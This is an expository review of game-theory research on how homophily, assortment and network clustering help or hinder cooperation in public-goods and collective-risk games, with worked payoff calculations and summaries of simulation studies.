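# Homophily and echo chambers in public-goods games: when clustering helps cooperation and when it hinders it

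## The public-goods game and what homophily means in it

A public-goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to a benefit that everyone in the group enjoys, including those who contribute nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the contributing to others. Homophily is the tendency to meet, link to or learn from people who are similar in some respect, such as wealth, faith or opinion. Game theorists have argued both that homophily preserves cooperation and that it destroys it.

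Johnson and Smirnov (2018), in *Inequality as information*, simulated agents who seek out partners about as rich as themselves and then cooperate with them. Each run began with a population of defectors, and in 79% of runs most agents had adopted this strategy by the end. By contrast, Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, found that cooperation among poor countries in their model fell from about 78% to about 25% when countries could copy only others of their own wealth class. Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2025), in *Disrespect Others, Respect the Climate?*, found both effects in a single model of climate and forest. Separating rich from poor left less forest standing when conditions favoured action on the climate, and more when they did not.

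The conflict arises partly because "homophily" means something different in each of these models. Understanding the differences requires knowing how the game works and the rule by which behaviour spreads in it.

### The linear game

In the standard version, n players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, and all n players share the result equally. Players who contribute are cooperators and the rest are defectors. The game is "linear" because the benefit rises in proportion to the number of contributors. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) treats it as the extension of two-player dilemmas to any number of players. With n = 2 and r between 1 and 2, it is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game that Johnson and Smirnov use. Each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated.

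In a group of five players with r = 3, each unit contributed becomes three units, split equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 for each unit they put in, and the other four players share the remaining 2.4. Each player's payoff depends on how much the other four contribute, as follows.

| Contributors among the other four | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
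| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In every row, a player earns 0.4 more by defecting. But if all five defect, they each get nothing, whereas they would each get 2 if everyone contributed. This kind of dilemma exists whenever r is greater than 1, so that a contribution benefits the group, and less than n, so that it leaves the contributor worse off.

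Real people behave somewhat differently. In laboratory versions of the game, most groups contribute something at first, and contributions tend to shrink over the rounds. How players respond to the incentives in the payoff table depends on how they revise their behaviour.

### How strategies spread

Most models in this field assume that players imitate others rather than plan ahead. A player compares earnings with another player and tends to switch to the other's strategy if it earned more. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, defend this assumption even for governments, arguing that governments revise their policies over time and watch what others do and achieve.

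A common version of the rule makes copying probabilistic. A player copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β measures how strongly earnings sway the decision. Pacheco and Santos set β at 3. In the five-player example, where defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators, a cooperator who looks at a defector would then switch with a probability of about 77%, and a defector who looks at a cooperator would switch with a probability of about 23%.

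In a very large population these individual switches average out into the replicator equation. Write x for the fraction of cooperators, and fC and fD for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fC − fD).

The last bracket determines the direction of change. Cooperators become more common if they earn more on average than defectors, and less common if they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) scales the speed of change. It is largest when the population is evenly split, because players with different strategies then meet most often, and zero when everyone behaves alike, because there is no other behavior to copy.

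What remains is to say who meets whom. The usual benchmark is a well-mixed population, and Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, spell out what it assumes. A player's n − 1 companions are a random sample of the whole population, and so are the players whose strategies compete with the player's own. Cooperators and defectors therefore have the same company on average, namely (n − 1)x cooperators, and they draw the same income from it. The only difference between them is the cooperator's own unit, which costs 1 and returns r/n. So

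fC − fD = r/n − 1,

whatever the value of x. Cooperation spreads only if r exceeds n.

When r exceeds n, contributors get back more than they put in, so there is no dilemma. Random mixing and imitation therefore support cooperation only when contributing is already in each person's own interest. In the example, the difference is −0.4, and a population that starts half cooperative falls to under 2% cooperators after ten units of time. Since the average payoff is 2x, average earnings fall from 1 to about 0.04. To claim that homophily rescues cooperation is thus to claim that cooperation can spread when r is below n.

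Within any one group, a defector finishes exactly 1 ahead of a cooperator, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator contributed. This is true whether r is 3 or 6. Players who compared themselves only with their current group would always see defectors earning more, even when contributing is in their own interest. The benchmark condition r > n holds only because players compare average earnings across many groups. Whom players play with and whom they compare themselves with are therefore separate matters, even in a population with no structure.

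### The collective-risk dilemma

Much of the work on rich and poor uses a different public-goods game, in which the group tries to prevent a loss. As Santos and Pacheco describe it, each member of a group starts with an endowment. Cooperators give up a fixed fraction of it and defectors give nothing. If at least M members contribute, the group meets its target and everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, there is a certain probability, called the risk, that everyone in the group loses what they have left.

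Their standard case has groups of six, a contribution of one tenth of the endowment, and a threshold of three contributors. Suppose the endowment is 1 and the risk is 50%. A player who knows that exactly two others will contribute can pay 0.1 and keep 0.9 for certain, or pay nothing and face an even chance of losing everything, so contributing is better. If three others are already contributing, a fourth contribution has no effect, and if nobody else contributes, a single contribution is wasted. The value of a contribution therefore depends entirely on what the others do, unlike in the linear game, where a contribution has the same effect whatever they do. A later section discusses the consequences.

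When endowments differ, the target becomes a sum of money. In Pacheco and Santos's model, a fifth of the countries are rich, with four times the endowment of the poor ones, and each cooperator gives the same proportion of its endowment. A rich cooperator gives 0.25, a poor one gives 0.0625, and a group of six needs 0.3. One rich and one poor contributor are enough to reach the target, but without a rich contributor it takes five poor ones.

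The standard measure of a population's performance in this game is group success, the share of groups that reach the target. Santos and Pacheco treat the risk as fixed. In the later paper, Pacheco and Santos let it fall as group success rises, and *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also ties the risk to the level of cooperation. This choice matters a good deal for the effect of homophily. Pacheco and Santos note that earlier work with a fixed risk found that cooperation collapses under homophily even when the risk is high. In their own model, cooperation weakens but does not collapse.

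### Similar in what, for what purpose, and by whose choice

Every model of homophily has to define what makes players similar. They may share traits such as strategy (cooperators with cooperators), wealth, a marker of identity, or opinion. Only similarity in strategy bears directly on who benefits from a contribution. The other traits help cooperators find each other only to the extent that they correlate with strategy.

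Even homophily by a single trait, such as wealth, can work in two ways. In Johnson and Smirnov's simulations, wealth is what an agent has earned in earlier games of the same generation. Defectors who exploit others grow richer than the agents they exploit, so wealth partly reflects past behaviour. An agent that looks for partners of similar wealth therefore tends to find others that behave as it does, which helps cooperators recognise each other. In Pacheco and Santos's model, wealth is a fixed class that doesn't depend on whether a country cooperates, so it doesn't help cooperators recognise each other.

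Homophily can affect whom people play with, whom they copy, or both. Perc and colleagues make the general point that a model must specify how groups form and, independently, who imitates whom. In Johnson and Smirnov's model, homophily affects the choice of partner, while strategies compete across the whole population. In Pacheco and Santos's model, groups form at random whatever the level of homophily, and the homophily parameter, h, affects only the choice of whom to copy. A member of one's own class has a weight of 1 in that choice and a member of the other class has a weight of 1 − h, so at h = 1 nobody copies anyone from the other class.

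The same value of h isolates the two classes to different degrees. In their population of 40 rich and 160 poor countries, when h is 0, a rich country looks to another rich one about 20% of the time and a poor country looks to another poor one about 80% of the time, because of group sizes alone. Sociologists call this baseline homophily, and call anything above it "inbreeding homophily". Raising h to 0.5 lifts the figures to about 33% for the rich and 89% for the poor, so the rich still look mostly to the poor.

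Wisniewski and colleagues also use an h that runs from 0 to 1. Players in their model gain social approval by conforming, and a higher h gives the other class's behaviour less weight in that approval. It also reduces copying between the classes. It does not divide the benefit, since rich and poor live with the same forest and climate. The payoffs in this model also differ from those in the linear game, because they combine a cost of acting, a perceived cost of warming and the pull of social norms, with no pool that the players multiply and share out. A value of h = 0.5 in this model is therefore not equivalent to h = 0.5 in Pacheco and Santos's.

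Similarity can be imposed or chosen. In both models with rich and poor classes, the modeller sets h and the players cannot change it. Johnson and Smirnov make the search for equals a strategy, which competes with plain cooperation and plain defection and could have died out. Imposing homophily lets a modeller test what more or less separation would do, but not whether people would keep themselves separate. When homophily is chosen, observations are harder to interpret. If cooperators live among cooperators, their neighbours may have made them cooperative, or they may have sought out cooperative neighbours.

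Results can also be ambiguous when a change in similarity changes something else too. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) first lets players interact only with others who have exactly the same trait, then also with those who have nearby traits. Average cooperation falls, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which a player does better by cooperating when their partner does not. But the looser rule also gives players more possible partners, and the paper notes a known result that more neighbours make cooperation harder to sustain. The fall may be due as much to the number of partners as to their being less similar.

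### Homophily, assortment, clustering and echo chambers

Homophily is a tendency to associate with similar people, whereas assortment is an outcome in which cooperators meet cooperators more often than they would by chance, whatever the cause. Assortment is usually measured by the index of assortativity, a, which is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. The index is zero in a large well-mixed population.

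Homophily by class produces assortment only if the classes already behave differently, so assortment can also be zero under complete homophily. If two classes of equal size play only among themselves and half of each class cooperates, cooperators and defectors both meet a cooperator half the time, so a = 0. If instead 80% of one class and 20% of the other cooperate, a cooperator meets a cooperator 68% of the time and a defector meets one 32% of the time, so a = 0.36.

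Assortment can also arise without homophily. On a grid where players stay put and copy their neighbours, strategies spread between adjacent players, so cooperators end up surrounded by other cooperators even though no player prefers similar neighbours.

Network clustering is a separate concept from clusters of cooperators. A cluster of cooperators is a patch of players who all cooperate, whereas a network's clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, none of those four are linked to each other, so the coefficient is zero. On a triangular grid it is 2/5. Clusters of cooperators can form on either grid. Perc and colleagues add that the difference between such grids matters much less in group games, because players who share a group affect each other's payoffs even if they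 aren't directly linked.

An echo chamber is a cluster whose members take information or example almost only from one another. They may still play with outsiders and share the benefits they produce with them. In Pacheco and Santos's model, the rich and the poor countries form two echo chambers at h = 1, but they still play in the same groups and depend on each other's contributions. In Johnson and Smirnov's simulations, agents who seek out equals are not in an echo chamber, because their strategy has to compete with every other strategy in the population.

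Homophily can lead to consensus as well as to echo chambers. Raoufi, Hamann and Romanczuk (2024), in *Messengers*, simulated mobile agents that estimate a quantity from what they sense and what they hear from others, and that move towards neighbours who agree with them. When the agents' communication range was long enough for the initial network to be connected, homophily brought them to a common estimate. With a shorter range, they split into clusters that agreed internally but disagreed with one another. These agents have opinions but no payoffs, so the simulations don't show how echo chambers affect contributions. They do suggest that a preference for similar company isolates a group only when contact with outsiders is already scarce.

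Some researchers hold that clustering protects cooperation, because cooperators who mostly meet one another receive more of the benefit their contributions produce and can therefore earn more than defectors even when r is below n. Others hold that separation endangers cooperation, because social groups that learn only from their own members miss the outside example that would have led their less willing members to contribute, so a target that needs everyone's effort goes unmet. Wisniewski and colleagues propose that a separated group with much to lose can agree to act by itself, whereas closer contact with other groups would have led it to do nothing, like the rest.

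## The view that like meeting like lets cooperation spread

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors interact with the same mix of people, so their earnings differ only by what cooperators lose on their own contributions. The case for clustering is that if cooperators have more cooperators around them than defectors do, they collect more from other people's contributions, and that extra income can outweigh the loss.

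The idea comes from biology. William Hamilton argued in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives who are likely to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. In 1982 Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza dropped the reference to kin and asked what happens when individuals meet their own type more often than by chance, for whatever reason. They found two thresholds for this tendency that apply to a broad class of two-player dilemmas, as Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015) recount in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*. Above the higher threshold, cooperation is the only strategy that can resist a few invaders once everyone uses it. Below the lower one, defection can resist them.

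The economist Theodore Bergstrom introduced the measure that most later work uses, the index of assortativity. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001; journal version 2003), Bergstrom calculated the index for games between relatives, with genetic or cultural inheritance, and showed how it connects to Hamilton's theory. In a companion paper on groups, Bergstrom (2002) found that selfishness prevails when groups form at random, and listed assortative matching, long-lived groups and norms backed by punishment among the forces that can sustain cooperation.

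### The condition for the linear game

Cooney and colleagues describe a simple way of forming groups that keeps the index, a, constant. With probability a, all n − 1 of a player's group-mates share the player's strategy. Otherwise they are a random sample of the population, in which a fraction x cooperate. The expected number of cooperating group-mates is then

(n − 1)[a + (1 − a)x] for a cooperator, and

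(n − 1)(1 − a)x for a defector.

A cooperator therefore has (n − 1)a more of them. Each one is worth r/n, and the cooperator also gets r/n back from its own unit, which cost 1. (Biologists usually write r for relatedness. Here it remains the multiplication factor.) The difference in earnings is

fC − fD = (r/n)(1 + (n − 1)a) − 1,

and cooperators earn more when

a > (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

This condition reduces to the old requirement that r > n when a = 0, and to r > 1 when a = 1. In the latter case, cooperation spreads whenever a contribution brings the group any net benefit.

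For five players and r = 3, the index must exceed 2/12, or 1/6. A player loses 0.4 by contributing and gains 0.6 from each cooperating companion, so cooperators break even when they average two thirds of a cooperating companion more than defectors do. With four companions, an index of 1/6 produces that difference. This is fairly mild clustering. In a population that is half cooperators, cooperators would meet a cooperator about 58% of the time and defectors would about 42% of the time. At an index of 0.25, cooperators earn 0.2 more than defectors, and a population that starts half cooperative reaches about 88% cooperators after ten units of time. Under random mixing, the same population fell below 2% cooperators.

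The required index rises with the size of the group, but only up to a point.

| Multiplication factor | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 | Very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| r = 3 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| r = 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

In a very large group, a cooperator gets back almost nothing from its own unit, so its income depends almost entirely on how many other members cooperate. The extra income it gets by meeting more cooperators than a defector does approaches ar, so the threshold for the index a tends to 1/r. This is probably the most impressive part of the case for clustering. Under random mixing, a group of a thousand needs r above a thousand, but with an index of 0.4, r = 2.5 is enough for a group of any size. This calculation does not show what could keep the index that high among a thousand people.

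Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, derive the same condition and rewrite it as a version of Hamilton's rule. In place of relatedness, they use how much more help cooperators receive than defectors from an average group member, themselves included. In the notation used here, this difference equals a + (1 − a)/n, and cooperation spreads when it exceeds 1/r, whatever the group size. At the threshold in the five-player example, it is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The second term is the cooperator's share of its own contribution, which is larger in small groups, so cooperation can spread there with less assortment.

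They also consider the reverse of clustering, in which every group contains exactly one cooperator, so only defectors have a cooperating companion. Cooperation then loses even if r exceeds n, so that each contributor gets back more than it pays in. With five players and r = 6, the cooperator gets 0.2 and each defector gets 1.2.

Within a mixed group, each defector still earns 1 more than each cooperator. Clustered cooperators earn more than defectors on average only because they are more often in groups with many cooperators.

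### Why the share of cooperators drops out

The condition does not depend on x, so assortment that is strong enough for cooperators to gain when they are 1% of the population is also strong enough when they are 99%. There is therefore no tipping point and no stable mixture of the two strategies.

This result assumes that the index stays the same as cooperation spreads, so a cooperator always has (n − 1)a more cooperating companions than a defector. It also assumes that the game is linear, so each cooperating companion adds r/n however many others contribute. In a linear game, only the average number of cooperating companions matters, so it makes no difference whether all four companions match the player one time in six or each matches separately with a probability of one in six. When the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute, as in the collective-risk dilemma, these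 two arrangements have different effects and a single index is no longer enough.

Cooney and colleagues show that the result also holds in finite populations. In their model, individuals reproduce one at a time, those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. In the linear game, more assortment raises the odds that the next change adds a cooperator rather than removes one, whatever the mix of strategies and however strongly payoffs affect reproduction. With a selection strength of 1, those odds in the five-player example are about 0.67 to 1 under random mixing and about 1.22 to 1 with an assortment index of 0.25.

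### People who choose what to do

So far each player has had a fixed strategy, which is a reasonable model of a gene or a habit but less so of a person who weighs up what to do. In *Homo Moralis* (working paper 2012, journal article 2013), Alger and Weibull let preferences evolve instead. Players meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences, and each chooses the action that best satisfies their own. Material payoffs then determine which preferences spread.

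Under some technical conditions, the preferences that resist invasion combine self-interest with a kind of morality. Write π(s, t) for the payoff from playing s against t. A player with these preferences maximises

(1 − κ)π(s, t) + κπ(s, s).

The first term is the player's actual payoff. The second is what the player would get if the other person did the same thing. Alger and Weibull liken this to Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. The weight κ is the "degree of morality". Their main result is that the stable value of κ equals the index of assortativity.

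In a two-player linear game with r = 1.5, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 whatever the other does, but if both contribute, each gains 0.5. A player with degree of morality κ contributes if −0.25(1 − κ) + 0.5κ is positive, that is, if κ exceeds 1/3. The earlier condition for fixed strategies gives the same threshold, since (2 − 1.5)/(1.5 × 1) is also 1/3. Clustering can thus favour people who contribute deliberately as well as people who contribute by habit.

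In this model, people with similar preferences have to cluster. Alger and Weibull consider such clustering common, because people tend to interact with kin, with others from the same area or school, and with those who share their culture, religion or values. This is plausible, but the size of the index in any real population remains an empirical question. The size matters because at an index of 0.1, nearly everyone in this game would defect.

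Beliefs can spread in the same way. In a model from *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (2025), people who overestimate how often cooperation is beneficial can prosper when they mostly meet others with the same bias, because both then invest more in public goods.

### Structural and selective assortment

Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza separated two sources of assortment. Structural assortment arises when players with different strategies end up in different surroundings without choosing them. This can happen when offspring stay close to their parents or neighbours copy one another. In an example from Cooney and colleagues, each nest has one adult, whose offspring behave as it does. The offspring have a fraction a of their encounters with nest-mates and the rest with the whole population. The next adult is nearly always born in the nest. The index of assortment is then a, even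 though no individual recognises or prefers its own kind.

Selective assortment arises when a player looks over several candidates, observes their strategies or some reliable sign of them, and picks one. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, analyse this process for games between pairs. A player sees k random candidates and picks one with the same strategy if there is one. A cooperator finds another cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − x)^k, and a defector ends up with a cooperator only if all k candidates cooperate, which has probability x^k. The index is therefore

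a = 1 − x^k − (1 − x)^k.

Unlike the constant index, this index depends on x and falls to zero at both ends of x's range. When either type is rare, its members seldom find each other, so rare defectors settle for cooperators and exploit them.

Izquierdo and colleagues' example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Apart from the scale, it is the two-player linear game with r = 1.5, so cooperators gain when the index exceeds 1/3. With two candidates to choose from, this happens when cooperators make up between about 21% and 79% of the population. Below 21% cooperation dies out, and above it the population settles at about 79%. With ten candidates the threshold falls to about 4% and the stable share rises to about 96%. Full cooperation is never stable, however many candidates there are,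 because a single defector among cooperators always gets the highest payoff. So when people choose their partners, the share of cooperators matters even in a linear game.

This model probably overstates somewhat how well cooperators do, because it counts only the interactions that a player initiates and leaves out what cooperators lose when defectors pick them.

The constant-index model has a different weakness, which Izquierdo and colleagues consider its main drawback. Under a constant index *a*, a player has a probability of at least *a* of meeting its own type even when nobody else of that type exists. This is less of a problem for kin, because a rare gene is likely to be present in its carrier's siblings, but it makes little sense for strangers choosing partners. Applied to strangers, the model will understate how hard it is for the first few cooperators to get started.

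Izquierdo and colleagues also examine players who prefer partners with a different strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma this makes little difference, since defection wins anyway. It matters much more in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In their example, random meetings lead half the population to cooperate. When each player chooses among ten candidates, a preference for similar partners raises the share of cooperators to about 97%, and a preference for different partners lowers it to about 3%. At 3%, the few cooperators meet almost only defectors and earn 1 from each meeting. A defector finds a cooperator among its ten candidates only about a quarter of the time, but it earns 4 when it does and nothing otherwise, so defectors also earn about 1 on average.

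Real players often have to judge potential partners by signs that are only partly reliable, such as wealth in Johnson and Smirnov's simulations. Bergstrom's 2001 paper also covers this case.

### Whether assortment can itself evolve

In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, Nax and Rigos (2015) model whether a population would adopt assortment by letting players vote on it. Players meet in pairs under a given index of assortment, and each then votes to raise or lower the index based on how well the last meeting went. Players who did well tend to vote for more assortment if their partner was of their own kind, and for less if not. The index and the share of cooperators change together.

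In the long run only two outcomes are stable: full assortment with everyone cooperating, and no assortment. Which one a population reaches depends on the payoffs and on where it starts. Nax and Rigos find that high levels of assortment and cooperation can develop in most prisoner's dilemmas. Populations tend to stay with random matching in games where one cooperator and one defector together earn much more than two cooperators.

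The snowdrift game shows why. If two cooperators who meet each earn less than half of what a defector earns against a cooperator, even they are dissatisfied and tend to vote for less assortment. Only cooperators who have met defectors are likely to vote for more, and they become fewer as assortment rises, so any increase reduces support for more assortment. If two cooperators each earn more than half of what the defector earns, they vote for more assortment, which creates more pairs of cooperators who vote the same way.

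The all-or-nothing result depends on assortment being free. Nax and Rigos acknowledge that intermediate levels of assortment could persist if sorting people were costly, as it presumably is in most real settings. The model also assumes that a population that votes for assortment can carry it out, which requires some way of telling cooperators from defectors. Nax and Rigos expect their results to carry over to public-goods games but do not show that they do.

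### Does assortment explain cooperation or restate it?

A sceptic could object that this is close to circular. Cooperation spreads if cooperators earn more, and they earn more if they receive enough extra cooperation. Saying that cooperators "assort" describes that extra cooperation but doesn't explain where it comes from.

Fletcher and Doebeli largely concede the point. Their framework does not specify what generates assortment, and they regard finding the mechanisms as the real problem. But they think the condition is still useful because it separates causes from accounting methods. Biologists have long disputed whether altruism evolves through benefits to kin or through competition between groups. Fletcher and Doebeli argue that these are often two ways of adding up the same benefits, and that both require cooperators to receive more help than defectors.

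They support this with a thought experiment in which two different genes each cause a microbe to produce a shared good. An experimenter always pairs carriers of one gene with carriers of the other, and pairs non-producers with each other. Neither gene ever helps copies of itself, yet both spread. Cooperation can therefore spread among individuals who are unrelated and alike only in that they cooperate. Even random meetings can be enough if behaviour is conditional. A player using tit-for-tat, who starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, receives more cooperation than a defector does.

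In *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, Iyer and Killingback (2020) also defend this view by arguing that kinship, reciprocity and population structure all work by producing assortment. A general result about assortment therefore gives reason to expect the same outcome from many mechanisms.

Researchers can also measure assortment instead of assuming it. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017) reports simulations in which groups form as agents move around. The assortment index is calculated from these groups, and cooperators increased when it satisfied Hamilton's rule. Movement alone could produce enough assortment for this to happen, which is more informative than the agreement with Hamilton's rule. That agreement is not very surprising, since the rule follows from the same payoffs.

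The reply seems to defend the condition adequately, since the condition states how much assortment a given game requires and can rule out mechanisms that provide too little. It is a weaker defence of treating the index as a constant. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023) notes that relatedness in structured populations depends on migration and even on which strategies are present. This can matter a great deal under homophily by class. In the earlier example of two separate classes, one 80% cooperative and the other 20%, the index was 0.36, well above the 1/6 that the five-player game requires. But if players copy freely across the classes, the two shares converge and the index drifts towards zero. If they copy only within their own class, each class is a well-mixed population in which defectors earn more. To sustain cooperation, a mechanism has to keep giving cooperators more cooperative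 partners than defectors get, even as strategies spread. The best-known candidate is what biologists call population viscosity, where offspring or imitators stay close to those they take after.

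## How networks build clusters of cooperators, and what breaks them

Population viscosity produces assortment even when players have no preference for similar company, because they copy only those near them. The size of this benefit is easiest to see on a square grid, where one can count every player's earnings by hand.

### Counting earnings on a square grid

In the standard model, each player occupies one site on a large grid and has four neighbours. Each player hosts a game with those neighbours and joins the four games they host, so everyone belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group, or 5 in total.

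The cooperator gets r/5 back from each of the five groups, or r in total, and the other payments go to twelve other players. It shares two groups with each of its four direct neighbours and each of its four diagonal neighbours, so each of those eight players gets 2r/5. It shares one group with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line, so each of them gets r/5.

Suppose cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them. The game hosted by a border cooperator and those hosted by its two neighbours along the border each contain four cooperators. The game hosted by the cooperator behind it contains five, and the game hosted by the defector opposite contains one. These five games receive 18 contributions in all, so the border cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector opposite has four cooperators in one of its games, one in each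 of three others and none in the fifth, so it earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27, whereas under random mixing r would have to exceed 5.

A defector alone among cooperators does much better. Each of its five games contains four cooperators, so it earns 4r and contributes nothing. Each of its neighbours has four cooperators in two games and five in the other three, and earns 23r/5 − 5. The defector earns more than they do if r is below 25/3, or about 8.33. So when r is between 2.27 and 8.33, cooperators win along a straight border, but a single defector who appears inside their territory still outearns its neighbours.

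The same kind of counting works for any arrangement.

| Arrangement | Cooperator earns | Adjacent defector earns | Cooperator leads when r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 18r/5 − 5 | 7r/5 | 2.27 |
| Corner of a 3 × 3 block of cooperators | 13r/5 − 5 | r | 3.13 |
| 2 × 2 block of cooperators | 11r/5 − 5 | r | 4.17 |
| 2 × 2 block of defectors | 4r − 5 | 14r/5 | 4.17 |
| Step in a border, comparing players in the same row | 3r − 5 | 2r | 5 |
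| Lone cooperator | r − 5 | 2r/5 | 8.33 |
| Lone defector | 23r/5 − 5 | 4r | 8.33 |

### What simulations find

In simulations of this grid, cooperators survive only if r exceeds 3.74 and drive out defectors only if it exceeds 5.49, according to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017). Between these values both strategies persist, and the share of cooperators changes gradually with r. *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?* (Perc, 2011) reports the same lower threshold, using a copying rule in which a player whose total earnings are one unit above a neighbour's passes on its strategy with a probability of about 88%.

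Cooperators need r to be higher than the straight-border threshold of 2.27 to survive, because borders do not stay straight. The simulations start from a random mixture, in which cooperators form small, ragged clumps. At r = 3 they would win along a straight border, but they lose at the corners of a 3 × 3 block and all around a 2 × 2 block. A border also becomes less favourable to cooperators when they advance. When a defector on a straight border switches to cooperation, it sticks out into the defectors' half and earns 12r/5 − 5, while the defectors on either side of it earn 9r/5. It earns less than they do when r is below 8.33. The cooperators behind it still do well, so the border moves back and forth, and its net direction depends on how often each arrangement comes up. Researchers use simulations because this is hard to work out by hand.

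At the upper end, defectors disappear well before r reaches 8.33 because, as they spread, they replace the cooperators they gain from. At r = 5.5, a lone defector still earns more than its neighbours, so some of them copy it. But once four defectors form a block, each earns 15.4, while the cooperators around them earn 17.

Cooperators' survival also depends on noise in copying, meaning how often players copy someone who earns less. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) varied this noise in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. When players on a square grid played in groups of five, cooperators could survive at a lower r the more reliably players copied the better earner. When they played in pairs on the same grid, some noise helped, and the spatial advantage vanished if copying was either perfectly reliable or random. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute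 the difference to the indirect links that shared groups create.

Clusters can also break differently when groups are large. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated groups of up to 445 players on the grid. In groups of five with r slightly too low, defectors advance along a front until no cooperators remain. In very large groups, cooperators at first nearly wipe out the defectors, so an observer who stopped the simulation early would wrongly conclude that cooperation had won. But the few surviving defectors are then in groups full of contributors, so they earn high payoffs and spread until no cooperators remain.

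Szolnoki and Perc nonetheless conclude that large groups favour cooperation, whereas Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, writes that larger groups need a higher multiplication factor. The statements are compatible because Szolnoki and Perc measure the multiplication factor, r, relative to group size. In one of their examples, cooperation fails with 301 players when r is 24% of the group size, and with five players when r is 74% of it. Both values are a little below the point at which cooperators could survive. But 24% of 301 is an r of about 72, whereas 74% of five is only 3.7. The grid therefore reduces the disadvantage of large groups compared with random mixing, but they still need a much higher r than they would with a constant index of assortativity, where r = 2.5 could be enough at any size.

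### A condition for any network

Most real networks are much less regular than a grid. In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) derive a condition for evolution to favour cooperation on any network whose links are mutual and equally strong. As on the grid, every player hosts a game with its neighbours, and a cooperator pays 1 in each game it joins. Players compare their average earnings per game. The process starts with one cooperator in a random position among N − 1 defectors. If earnings had no influence, the cooperator's strategy would eventually take over with probability 1/N. Evolution favours cooperation if the influence of earnings raises this probability above 1/N.

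The derivation traces strategies backwards in time. Two players behave alike if both got their strategy, directly or through others, from the same earlier player. Write τij for the expected time, counted backwards, until the lines of copying that lead to players i and j meet. It is zero if i and j are the same player. Otherwise,

τij = 1 + ½(average of τjl over i's neighbours l) + ½(average of τil over j's neighbours l).

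Each pair of players has one such equation, and a computer can solve the equations together. Two players with a long meeting time are unlikely to share a strategy.

The next step is to work out who benefits. For each group that i belongs to, take the average of τjm − τim over all its members m, and then average over i's groups. The result, Υij, measures how much more closely i's companions resemble i than they resemble j. If players imitate by comparing themselves with a random neighbour, evolution favours cooperation when

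r > (sum of τij over all linked pairs) / (sum of Υij over all linked pairs),

counting each link in both directions. The numerator reflects the cost of contributing, which separates two neighbours only if they behave differently. The denominator reflects the extra contributions that a player receives when its companions are like it.

In a fully connected network, everyone belongs to the same groups, so companions cannot resemble i more than j. The denominator is therefore zero, and no value of r is high enough. This restates the earlier point that players who see only one group always see defectors earning more.

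In a star, many players are each linked only to a central hub. The threshold is 4 for any number of players, at least when the outer players compete to pass their strategy to the hub. Each outer player joins two games, one with the hub alone and one with the whole population. All outer players receive the same amount from the large game and from the hub's contributions. The only difference is that a cooperating outer player contributes 2 in total and gets r/2 back from its small game, so it earns more than a defecting one when r exceeds 4. Under the other copying rules that Wang and Su study, the threshold approaches 4 as the star grows. A star therefore lets cooperation spread even when the hub's group has thousands of members.

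The condition is exact only under weak selection, where differences in earnings barely affect who copies whom. Wang and Su defend this assumption by arguing that many other things influence a person's success. Under weak selection, clusters also form mostly by chance, with only a slight influence from the game.

They also calculated the threshold for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under each copying rule, the threshold was 30 or lower in about 99% of these networks, and only fully connected networks ruled out cooperation at every r. In pairwise donation games, where a cooperator pays to benefit one other player and gets nothing back, no network supported cooperation when players compared themselves with a neighbour. Wang and Su see this as a fundamental advantage of public-goods games.

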